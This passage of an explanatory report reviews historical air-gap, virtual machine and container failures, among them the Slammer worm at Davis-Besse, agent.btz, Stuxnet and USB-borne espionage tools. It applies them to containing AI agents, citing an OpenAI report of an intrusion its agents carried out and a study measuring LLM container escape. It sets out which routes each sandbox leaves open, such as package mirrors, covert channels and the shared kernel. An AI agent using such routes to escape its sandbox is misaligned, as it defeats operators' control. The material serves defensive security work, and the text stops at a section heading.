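# What past air-gap, virtual machine and container failures imply for containing AI agents

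## How air gaps, virtual machines and containers isolate a computer

Isolating a program or a whole computer means preventing it from reading or changing anything outside a boundary its operator has set. Armed forces and banks keep some networks disconnected from the internet. Cloud companies separate customers who share a physical machine, and software developers test untrusted code where it can do little damage. AI companies now use the same techniques to contain agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A sandbox is any restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting what lies outside it. A program escapes when it gains access to the surrounding machine or network against the operator's intent.

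Most isolation relies on three techniques. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and other networks. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running on a shared physical machine. A container is a group of processes (running programs) that have a restricted view of their machine and share its operating system with everything else on it. Each technique has had publicly known failures, caused by weak designs, coding mistakes, wrong settings and gradual neglect. Those failures are one guide to how well the same techniques will contain AI agents.

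### The kernel, the host and the catalogue of flaws

The host is the machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls the disks and network cards. Ordinary programs cannot access the hardware directly. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks the program's privileges (what its account may do) before complying. The kernel itself has no such limits, so anyone who takes control of it controls every program on the machine.

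Network egress is the traffic that leaves a machine or network, and egress rules limit where that traffic may go. These rules are separate from the sandbox, so an operator can isolate a program very well from its host and still leave its network access unrestricted.

A security flaw found in a product usually goes into a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, under a CVE number that combines the year with a serial number. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and in Visual Studio 2022 that let an attacker inject commands. Its severity score is 7.8 out of 10, and version 17.14.12 contains the fix. Because the catalogue covers products, a count of CVEs misses most operator mistakes, such as plugging in the wrong cable or leaving a permission too wide on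 one machine.

### A program that may install packages

A simple example shows what each technique leaves open. Suppose a program needs to install software packages, but its operator wants it to get nothing else from the internet. Packages are ready-made pieces of software that other programs build on, and developers publish them in large public collections called registries. A common solution is a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the registries and passes them on, so that the program connects only to the mirror. OpenAI used this arrangement to train and test its agents in 2026, according to its August 2026 technical report on an intrusion those agents had carried out.

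### What an air gap still shares

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. So even air-gapped systems are expected to exchange data. An isolated system needs updates and its users need its results, and someone has to carry both.

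*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists the remaining ways into an air-gapped system: portable drives, hardware and software suppliers, configuration errors, and employees whom an attacker deceives or who abuse their own access. It also describes how malicious software can use the sound, light, heat and radio waves that a computer gives off to signal to a receiver outside. This works only if the software is already on the isolated system and the receiver is within range.

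Behind an air gap, the operator has to fill the package mirror from a disk, so the program can install only the package versions on that disk. The program can also try to connect to every other computer on the isolated network, because an air gap doesn't separate the computers inside it from each other.

### What a virtual machine still shares

The hypervisor is the software that runs VMs and keeps them apart from each other and from the host. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018) compares it to an operating system kernel, which separates programs. The hypervisor separates whole simulated computers, called guests, each with its own kernel. It gives every guest a share of the processor and memory and controls which devices each guest can use. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, and others run on top of a conventional operating system.

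When the example program saves a package inside a VM, the guest's own kernel handles the system call and writes to a simulated disk. Often this disk is host software that turns the write into a change in a real file. A request to the mirror similarly goes through a simulated network card, then over a virtual network that the hypervisor platform also maintains. Even if the program took complete control of the guest kernel, it would still be inside the VM. To get further by this route, it would need a fault in the hypervisor or in one of the simulated devices, all of which must accept input from the guest to work.

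Guest and hypervisor also run on the same processor. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which proposes a hypervisor to hold dangerous AI models, points out that parts of the processor can contain traces of both at once. These parts include caches, which are small fast memories, and branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next. Such traces can leak information from the hypervisor to the guest, but a leak alone does not let the guest run anything on the host.

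### What a container still shares

A container starts from an image, a bundle that should hold only the application and the libraries it needs, and uses the host's kernel instead of its own, as Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (2017), a bulletin from the US standards agency. The files and processes visible to the example program inside a container look like those of a whole machine. But the program saves each package through a system call to the kernel that also serves the host and every other container on it, so a flaw in that kernel may let programs escape from any of those containers.

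Operators can limit a container's access to the host's kernel by listing which system calls the container may make. Chandramouli and colleagues advise blocking the calls that load new code into the kernel or restart the host, and denying containers access to certain system directories. These restrictions depend on settings, so two containers on the same software can differ greatly in how well they are isolated.

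Engineers usually rank VMs above containers for isolation. Williams, Koller and Lum (2018) give the conventional reason in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud*: a VM makes simpler, lower-level requests of the host, so isolation depends on less of the host's code. They accept this reason but dispute the conclusion, because they think moving parts of the kernel into unprivileged space would bring the same benefit without a VM. The kernel developer James Bottomley is more cynical. According to the Linux news site LWN, he thinks hosting companies like VMs because a VM leaves the customer responsible for the kernel inside it. His complaint matters more to a customer who wants protection from outsiders than to an operator who wants to contain something inside the VM. The operator is confining the VM's kernel too, so containment depends on the thin layer beneath it.

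Even so, a VM still relies on the host's kernel. According to *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of VMs and containers, a VM may run as a process in the host's operating system or as a module in its kernel, so it exposes different parts of the host than a container does.

For the program that may install packages, the position is as follows.

| Isolation | What the operator has cut off | What the program can still reach |
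|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Every outside network | Its own machine, including the kernel; other computers on the isolated network; the packages on the disk and, through them, the work of their suppliers; any drive that later goes back out; the staff who carry drives and read its output; the sound, light, heat and radio waves around the machine |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's files, programs and kernel; other guests; the internet, apart from the mirror | Its own guest operating system, kernel included; the hypervisor and the simulated devices; the shared parts of the processor; the virtual network; any passwords or keys inside the VM; the mirror, and perhaps whatever the mirror can reach |
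| Container | The files and processes of the host and of other containers; the internet, apart from the mirror | Its own files and processes; the host's kernel, through system calls; the shared parts of the processor; any host directory or control service that the operator has opened to it; any passwords or keys inside the container; the mirror, and perhaps whatever the mirror can reach |

### The confinement problem

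Both the VM and the container can reach the mirror, and a better hypervisor or kernel would not change that. Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagining a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson defined the confinement problem as how to constrain a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. This is narrower than preventing escape, since a program can leak data without leaving its sandbox. A leak is also harder to notice. Lampson observed that it generally leaves no sign, unlike the wrong answers from a program that does its job badly.

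The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical because it rules out even requests to the operating system, some of which look innocuous but can carry a message. The substitute was a rule of transitivity, under which the operator must either confine or trust any program that a confined program calls. Trusting a program means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help the confined program leak it. The lowest layer of the system must always be trusted in this way. For Lampson, that layer was the supervisor, roughly what people now call the kernel.

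The package mirror is a problem under this rule. An operator cannot fully confine it, because it has to fetch packages from the internet, and so must trust it to withstand whatever the confined program sends. That is a demanding requirement for a server built to distribute software.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, that one program writes to and another reads. Legitimate channels are outputs with a proper purpose that can also carry leaked information; Lampson's example was the bill for the program's services. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the machine's load, were never meant to carry information. A mirror can offer all three, because it may store files, it receives the names of the packages the program wants, and the timing of the requests may be visible to others. Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert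 channels was to let the caller decide everything that goes into them. For the mirror, the operator would fix the packages and the schedule in advance. Where that is impractical, an operator can limit how much leaks. Lampson did not expect anyone to find "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Requirements for an enforcing mechanism

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written by a panel for the US Air Force, considered the threat from a malicious user who has legitimate access to a shared computer and can write programs on it. The panel proposed that the trusted part of the system should be a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

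Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson then checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. To read or write data, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Even if the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Nor was the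 system protected from tampering, since several teams had already broken in. Such teams had so far succeeded against every system they attacked, and Anderson warned that if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown.

The panel saw two ways to build something better: a secure operating system that all users share, or a control program that gives each user a virtual machine. Today's containers broadly resemble the first and VMs the second. Size is a weakness for containers because their boundary is the host's kernel, and the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of source code, much of it for particular hardware. A hypervisor can be far smaller. An air gap has hardly any mechanism to verify, but people have to check what crosses it. The mirror fits the scheme worst because the egress rule that blocks the program from the internet applies to the program's own traffic,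 and the mirror's traffic goes out under a different rule.

Anderson's model also assumes some things, including physical security, correct identification of users and hardware that works properly, so it doesn't cover disks carried by hand or processors that leak data. Its three requirements still appear almost word for word in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls. The control is in none of the standard baselines, not even the one for high-impact systems.

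### What sets an agent apart

An intruder normally has to find a way to run code on a machine before a sandbox comes into play, whereas an agent can run code from the start because its operator wants it to. The tests in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore measure only whether an agent can get out. In most of the tasks, the agent has root privileges, the highest on a Linux system, within its container. The paper also reports that large providers typically rely on stripped-down VMs or similar barriers, while much of the open-source software for agents uses ordinary containers for speed and compatibility.

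Like AI agents, cloud customers run whatever code they like, and VMs isolate that code every day. But a cloud customer usually has open internet access, and the provider mainly has to protect the host and other customers. The operator of an agent often wants to restrict the network as well. Anderson's malicious user is perhaps the closest precedent, although an agent may behave like one without meaning any harm, because it keeps looking for a way to finish its task. The operator also cannot inspect the program beforehand, as one might with Lampson's hired service, because an agent writes its commands as it goes, in response to what it finds.

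An agent also needs things from outside to be useful. One that writes software needs packages, and one that answers questions may need documents from the web. OpenAI's containers came with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and the company controlled the network boundary separately from the container. It intended some workloads to run with no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages, so the rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. OpenAI describes the result as a balance between security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

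## Design flaw, implementation flaw, misconfiguration or drift

Past isolation failures have to be sorted by cause before anyone can say which ones AI agents are likely to repeat. The remedy also depends largely on the cause. For example, a yearly review of firewall exceptions may catch one that everyone has forgotten, but it won't fix a bug in the hypervisor.

### Four causes and their tests

A design flaw is a weakness that would still cause a failure if all the code matched the design, every setting were as intended and every update were in place. GCOS III, the system Anderson's panel examined, had such a flaw because its designers meant most of it to run unchecked.

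An implementation flaw is a mistake in the code that makes a system do something its design, though sound, rules out. For example, the package mirror might be designed to accept only requests for packages, but a malformed request makes it run the sender's instructions. The maker can usually fix this with a patch, whereas a design flaw is present in every implementation that follows the design and may take a redesign to remove.

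A misconfiguration is a setting that was wrong from the start, in software that works as written. Suppose the operator means to let a sandbox reach only the mirror, but the initial firewall rule allows a range of addresses covering the whole internal network. No patch will help, because the firewall is working correctly.

Operational drift is the gradual loss of a protection that once held. The sandbox would have ended up in the same state if the operator had typed the right address but later opened the wider range for an urgent job and forgotten to close it. Because only the history would differ, an investigator needs dated records, such as change logs, to tell drift from misconfiguration.

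Design and implementation flaws arise when a system is built, while misconfiguration and drift arise when it is run. The system here is the whole sandbox, including the services it is allowed to reach, so an operator who combines sound products in an unsound way has introduced a design flaw, even without writing any code.

NIST's *The Common Misuse Scoring System* uses a similar scheme, with categories for software flaws (errors of both design and coding), configuration issues, and the misuse of legitimate features. It has no separate category for drift, which makes sense for a system that scores severity, since an open port is equally dangerous whether someone opened it last week or on the first day. The history matters more for predicting what will recur, because careful installation can prevent a misconfiguration, but the system can still drift at any time afterwards.

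### Three forms of drift

An operator's own staff can cause drift by allowing exceptions, each for a reason, that together remove a protection. For example, they might add a firewall exception for one project, or get into the habit of carrying drives across an air gap unchecked because earlier ones were clean.

Patch lag is the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when its fix is installed on a given machine. During that time the machine is unchanged, but outsiders have learned how to attack it.

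An outdated threat judgement is a risk decision that was reasonable when made but that nobody revisited as capabilities grew. This can happen even if neither the system nor public knowledge of its flaws changes. A sandbox that was adequate for a model that could barely use a command line may be inadequate for that model's successor, even if the sandbox is fully patched and has no exceptions. This form is worth watching for because OpenAI has said that it set its network rules according to its understanding of the threat at the time.

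### Why protections decay

The main theories of drift come from studies of industrial and military accidents. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

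Extra layers of defence can hide this movement, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to degenerate over time when cost pressure dominates. A department's margin also depends on what other departments have done to their own defences, which it usually can't see. Rasmussen's example was the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for things like the ship's design, passenger numbers and timetable had each tried to save time or money. Their combined decisions meant that a single act could set off an accident.

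*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced this behaviour in various scenarios. This supports the theory's logic, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions can't show how often real organisations behave that way.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook studied a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He attributed it partly to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A shortcut that saves effort and causes no accident soon becomes the normal way to work. In *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (2011), Leemann adds that people follow procedures less closely when the procedures are too strict. By the same reasoning, an egress rule that stops engineers from doing their jobs will probably accumulate exceptions.

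At NASA, people drifted into accepting a possible danger while following the rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Engineers had been finding O-ring damage after flights for years. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how she reconstructed their decisions from NASA's records. Engineers would identify the damage as a possible danger, analyse it and then reclassify it as an acceptable risk. When the next mission succeeded, the decision became a precedent for flying with the same problem. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

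The warnings before the Challenger disaster were less clear at the time than they look now. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, and some was so frequent that it became routine. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, and a thick package of charts was cut to two pages and a ten-minute presentation by the time it reached the top review. NASA made many changes after Challenger, but some did not last, and 17 years later the shuttle Columbia was destroyed by foam debris, which engineers had also learned to accept.

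The kinds of drift that Snook and Vaughan describe need different checks. An auditor can find Snook's kind by comparing practice with the written procedure. That audit would have missed much of what happened at NASA, Vaughan's case, where signed waivers recorded that people had followed the rules. Finding Vaughan's kind requires comparing today's standard with the original one.

All three theories are based on accidents, so we can't use them to estimate how many organisations drift for years without one. They are more useful for explaining how a protection could lapse than for predicting whether it will.

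### Hard cases for the scheme

Some software, including some container software, has unsafe default settings. If the operator leaves them unchanged, the software runs as its maker specified, which suggests a design flaw. But the code also works as written and a setting was wrong from the start, which suggests a misconfiguration.

US agencies hold both operators and manufacturers responsible. NSA and CISA (2023), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, put default configurations first in their list of the ten most common misconfigurations at large organisations. In announcing the list, CISA (2023) also stressed that manufacturers should make products secure by design, to reduce the burden on network defenders. In practice, a failure can be classed as a misconfiguration if the operator could have chosen a safe setting and kept the functions it needed, and as a design flaw otherwise.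 This test favours manufacturers, because many operators never change the defaults, so it is also worth recording when the unsafe setting was the default.

A known flaw that nobody has patched is harder to classify. The agencies' list includes poor patch management among the misconfigurations, according to TechSpot's *US cyberdefense agencies NSA and CISA disclose top 10 security misconfigurations*. That label fits if the operator installed the machine without a fix that was already available. If the machine was fully up to date when installed and fell behind later, the missing patch is a case of drift. The flaw itself is still an implementation flaw, so the incident has two causes. If an attacker uses the flaw before its maker knows of it (a zero-day), there is no patch lag.

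Every machine has some patch lag, even if only for an hour, so the length of the lag matters more than whether there was any. A week's delay while an operator tests a patch is very different from six months in which nobody knows the patch exists.

Some features that users require are also risky. NIST defines feature misuse vulnerabilities as those in which a software feature also provides a way to compromise the system. The package mirror is an example because its requests can leak information. If the operator permits only what the task needs and the program can still get information out, the sandbox has a design flaw, though perhaps one the operator knowingly accepted. If the operator permitted more than the task ever needed, the problem is misconfiguration. If the task once needed the access but no longer does, the problem is drift.

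### The Slammer worm at Davis-Besse

In January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, disabled two monitoring systems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's network was connected to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy, so this was not an air-gap failure. The incident is a good test of the scheme because the public record covers the flaw, the missed fix and the route the worm took.

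The worm, called Slammer, spread by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program. The CERT Coordination Center, which tracks security flaws, describes this one in *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 contains stack buffer overflow* (2002). A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold, and this one let an attacker run code on the server. The center advised administrators to install Microsoft's patch and suggested a firewall block as a workaround.

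FirstEnergy's corporate firewall already had that block. NRC (2003), a notice that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to reactor operators in August, gives the best account of how the worm got in anyway. A consultant who provided software to FirstEnergy had a T1 line, a dedicated data link, that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. On 25 January the worm infected a server at the consultant's company, then spread over the T1 line to the corporate network and from there to the plant's network.

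The worm's traffic had begun to slow the plant's computers that morning. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows critical plant readings, and it was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm existed only in the server's memory, so staff could remove it by shutting the server down. They disconnected the server from the site network, installed the patch and reconnected it.

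The plant's control and protection functions kept working. NRC rules required safety-related systems to be isolated or only to send data to other systems, according to *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003), and an analogue backup of the display panel was unaffected. Luckily, the reactor had also been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over its vessel (CBS News, *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*). In a letter to the NRC, Congressman Edward Markey (2003) asked what the consequences would have been with the plant fuelled and running.

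The NRC named two primary causes, the line behind the firewall and the engineers not knowing about the patch. It had issued a security order in February 2002 warning operators about external connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

The NRC dates the patch to 10 July 2002, but *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, which Ahmad (2002) posted to a security mailing list, is dated 24 July. The CERT Coordination Center also gives 24 July as the date the flaw was disclosed. Counting from 24 July, the plant's server had gone without the patch for 185 days when Slammer arrived.

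| Condition at Davis-Besse | Cause | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow in SQL Server 2000 | Implementation flaw | Slammer could not have spread at all |
| Plant server unpatched for 185 days | Drift (patch lag) | The worm could not have infected that server |
| Consultant's line behind the firewall | Drift (an exception) if the firewall came first, otherwise misconfiguration | The worm would not have entered the corporate network by this route |

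The NRC's notice doesn't give dates for the line or the firewall, so the failure could have been misconfiguration or drift. Either way, it was a failure of operation. The two broad groups are often easier to apply than the four causes because they don't require knowing when a setting went wrong.

The lack of a firewall between the plant and corporate networks at Davis-Besse does not meet the test for a design flaw. FirstEnergy added one after the infection, and an earlier one with the same block could have stopped the worm. But some extra barrier would have prevented almost any accident, so a missing barrier counts as a design flaw only if the failure would have got past all the specified barriers in working order. The corporate firewall would have blocked the worm if no line had bypassed it.

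### Mixed causes and hindsight

A cause is necessary if the incident would not have happened without it. An incident can have several necessary causes because defences are often layered, and an intruder has to get past every layer. The Slammer worm needed a flaw to exploit, a server without the fix and a way around the firewall. Shares of incidents by cause can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent. For example, a survey could correctly find patch lag in 60 per cent of incidents and misconfiguration in 50 per cent.

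Rasmussen warned against stopping at a single root cause. If many people's ordinary decisions have weakened a system and only the one that triggered an accident is removed, something else will probably trigger the next one. FirstEnergy went beyond the patch. It set up monitoring and filtering of data entering the plant network, required staff to document all external connections to its internal network, and created a process for engineers to review patches and install them in an acceptable time.

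Hindsight makes it easy to find people to blame. Rasmussen noted that rules are practically never followed to the letter, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke one. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident even found violations where there were none. Its members were angry that a NASA manager had repeatedly waived a launch restriction, because they thought waiving it meant ignoring it. Vaughan later learned that a waiver was a formal document, issued after an extra review. She had also started out assuming misconduct, and gave up that assumption only in the 13th month of her research.

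Something similar happened after Davis-Besse. Markey asked the NRC whether FirstEnergy had been penalized for its staff "falsely claiming to have addressed" the T1 line issue. The NRC's notice records only that one group dealt with the order and did not inform another. The NRC told Markey that FirstEnergy had not violated NRC requirements. A protection can therefore lapse without anyone breaking a rule, so a count of violations is a poor measure of drift.

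Hindsight tends to make people overcount operational failures, because warnings look clearer after an accident. Outdated threat judgements can also be overcounted, because an organisation explaining its own failure has an interest in describing a bad decision as reasonable at the time. That description needs evidence from before the incident, such as a dated risk assessment and a later sign that the threat had grown.

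From here on, when an incident has mixed causes, this report records every necessary cause and then puts the incident in one of the two groups. It counts as a failure of operation if the system would have withstood the failure had its operator acted on the fixes, safe settings and warnings available the day before. Otherwise, it counts as a failure of making. Under this rule, Davis-Besse is a failure of operation, with Microsoft's implementation flaw also recorded as a cause. The rule favours makers, because once a patch exists, the incidents it would have prevented count against operators, however many patches they have to install. The record of necessary causes still shows the maker's part in those incidents.

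## How air-gapped networks were reached

The Davis-Besse network that the Slammer worm infected had no air gap. Malicious software has also reached air-gapped networks, and in nearly every publicly documented case it travelled on a USB drive that somebody plugged in. Often that person was doing their job, because an isolated network still needs data from outside. This makes it hard to classify the cause as poor handling of the drives or as a network design that couldn't work without them.

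### What 17 attacks had in common

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every framework, or set of malicious programs that work together, that researchers then knew of for attacking air-gapped networks. It drew on findings from more than ten organisations and some of its own analysis. It counted 17 frameworks over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020.

ESET's researchers had no agreed definition of air-gap malware, so they debated and settled on their own. They included a framework if it had a hidden offline way to pass information between the isolated system and the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. This excludes worms that stray onto an isolated network and never report back, and programs designed only for destruction. ESET's finding that all 17 frameworks were built for espionage is therefore partly a result of its definition.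 At least one framework could also carry out sabotage.

All 17 frameworks used USB drives to carry data across the gap, although the definition did not require any particular medium. All 17 also attacked Windows computers. At least 13 used either malicious shortcut files or autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program as soon as someone connects a drive. These methods got the software onto the first isolated machine or helped it spread from there. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcut files over the previous decade.

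In most of the frameworks, the attacker worked entirely remotely, first infecting an internet-connected computer, typically through something as ordinary as a malicious email attachment. The malware on that computer then waited for a USB drive, which an employee carried across the gap and later carried back with stolen files on it. The rarer "offline" frameworks used no internet-connected computer and seem to have relied on someone at the site. Armed forces still worry about such insiders. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) covers a warning from the head of the Indian Air Force about its isolated networks.

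About half the frameworks could only send data out. Their operators could not update the software or give it new orders, so it did what it was already programmed to do, usually finding and copying files. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* describes how Ramsay gathered documents into a hidden folder to be collected later. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted only a few simple commands. An AI agent behind an air gap would not have this limitation, because it could work out its next step without outside instructions.

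ESET's count is probably too low. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back, and air-gapped computers send none. Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew of three only from the Vault 7 leak of CIA documents. An attack that used a rarer route might have gone unnoticed.

### Old worms on unchecked drives

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Deputy defence secretary William Lynn later said the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to CHDS, a homeland security centre. The worm on the drive, agent.btz, spread on both networks. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Until then, Lynn said,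 "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) identifies the worm as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that copied itself from drive to computer and back again. Symantec had rated SillyFDC a very low risk in 2007. Turning off autorun would have stopped it from spreading this way. The military could have done this and still used its drives, so the failure was a misconfiguration, although it began as an unsafe default in Windows.

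The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how their users had configured them, but could not get an answer in over a month. The military banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010, made security training and patching mandatory, and brought forward a new system for detecting threats. The episode helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

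Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some of the people who worked on the clean-up were not convinced, and one officer told Shachtman that months of forensic work had never settled the question. Whether the worm leaked anything is also unclear. The secret and top secret networks had only very limited connections to the internet, so a worm inside them would have had difficulty sending data out. These uncertainties don't change the classification, because the worm would have got in through the same setting whether the drive came from a spy or a careless soldier.

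Japan's army had a similar failure 16 years later. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper Nikkei, based on internal army documents. In February 2025 a soldier at Itami, near Osaka, complained of a slow computer, and a scan found malware from a USB drive. The army then found the same malware on six of eight drives it had acquired during earthquake relief in March 2024. People had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

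The army published its own inquiry on 15 September 2026, and *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) summarises it in Japanese. Army rules forbade members to use drives they had brought in themselves and required a virus check every time a drive was used, but members broke both rules. Someone brought in the drive, and staff registered it as army property during the relief work. From April 2024 they used it on several systems, including some cut off from the internet. The inquiry could not establish where the drive came from.

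The two accounts differ on how much harm followed. Nikkei described a China-linked virus spreading inside a secure network. The defence ministry said the malware was an old type that only copied itself. The ministry also said it had found no leak and no spread to connected systems, and it has not confirmed that the malware came from China. If the ministry is right, the army was lucky that the malware only copied itself, because the army's procedures would have let in more harmful malware just as easily.

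This was an operational failure, probably a case of Snook's practical drift, in which staff under pressure stop following a written procedure. An audit comparing the drives in use with purchase records would have found the problem. The army now has to record where each drive came from.

The case also led to a rare measurement of how common infected drives are. Japan's government announced an audit of USB use in local governments, according to *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case* (Seo, 2026). *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知* (林, 2026) reports that Mie prefecture checked more than 10,000 of its drives and found malware on 47, all of it old and inactive. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 200, an organisation with 500 such drives would still expect about two to carry malware, even if no spy had targeted it.

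### Stuxnet and a flaw with no fix

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of malware that crossed an air gap and caused physical destruction. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. One of the flaws it exploited, CVE-2010-2568, was a mistake in how Windows handled shortcut files. The flaw let code on a USB drive run without the user choosing to start it, and ESET calls it the most famous flaw of this kind.

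The flaw was still a zero-day when attackers began to use it, so no patch existed. Turning off autorun, which would have stopped agent.btz, gave no protection. A virus scanner would probably have missed the worm too, because security companies had not yet seen it. The plant could have refused all USB drives, but only if it had another way to bring in the files it needed.

Stuxnet therefore counts as a failure of making, because it needed an implementation flaw in Windows. This assumes the usual account, in which the worm reached Natanz on a drive and through that flaw, but no government has published a full account. A contractor who knowingly carried the worm in would not have needed the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in August 2010, so any isolated computer that Stuxnet infected through the same flaw much later would be a case of patch lag. Air-gapped computers are prone to patch lag because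 someone has to carry each update to them.

### Custom tools and patient attackers

Agent.btz was an old worm, but some groups write new software for each target. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how GoldenJackal used its own tools against air-gapped systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly used a second, more modular toolset against a government organisation in a European Union country. In both cases it aimed to steal confidential data.

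The group again relied on USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* says the group stole sensitive information from air-gapped systems on at least three occasions, but that count includes the embassy twice. Nobody has firmly identified the group. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* says the group had earlier victims in countries such as Iran, Pakistan and Turkey, and notes small overlaps with Turla, a group linked to Russia.

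These intrusions are harder to classify than agent.btz. A virus check might well have missed tools that no security company had seen before. But in December 2021, five months before the first recorded activity at the EU organisation, ESET had published more general advice. It recommended cleaning every drive before it enters the isolated network, leaving USB ports working only where staff need them, and stopping computers from running programs directly from a drive. Windows could already block such programs when the embassy intrusion began. GoldenJackal exploited a misconfiguration if the victims had left that protection off without needing to, or a design flaw in the transfer route if they had followed all this advice and the tools still got through. Misconfiguration is more likely, but that is only a guess based on how few organisations take every precaution.

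Attackers were still pursuing this method four years after ESET's study. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The campaign's tools attack Windows and use removable drives to pass commands in and data out. Zscaler names no isolated network that the group breached, so the campaign is evidence of intent and capability rather than of another failure.

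### Air gaps that existed only on paper

Some networks have a cable or wireless link where their owners believed there was an air gap. The consultant's line at Davis-Besse was a similar unprotected connection, though it bypassed a firewall rather than an air gap.

The best-known evidence that such connections are common comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which assesses the security of industrial companies. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the department's cybersecurity operations centre, told a congressional subcommittee that in hundreds of these assessments, the assessors had never found the network that ran the industrial equipment fully separated from the company's business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

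McGurk's figures are old, and they don't show how many of the companies thought they had an air gap. Some of the connections were presumably deliberate, because managers want to see production data. Even so, the figures are a reason not to rely on an operator's word that a network is isolated. Chilton's month without an answer is another, because an organisation that doesn't know how many computers it has can't be sure what each one is connected to.

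Usually nobody can tell whether an undocumented connection is a misconfiguration or drift, because there is no record of when it was made. Both are failures of operation, and the remedy for both is to inspect the cables and scan for wireless links instead of relying on the network diagram.

### Leaks by sound, light, heat and radio

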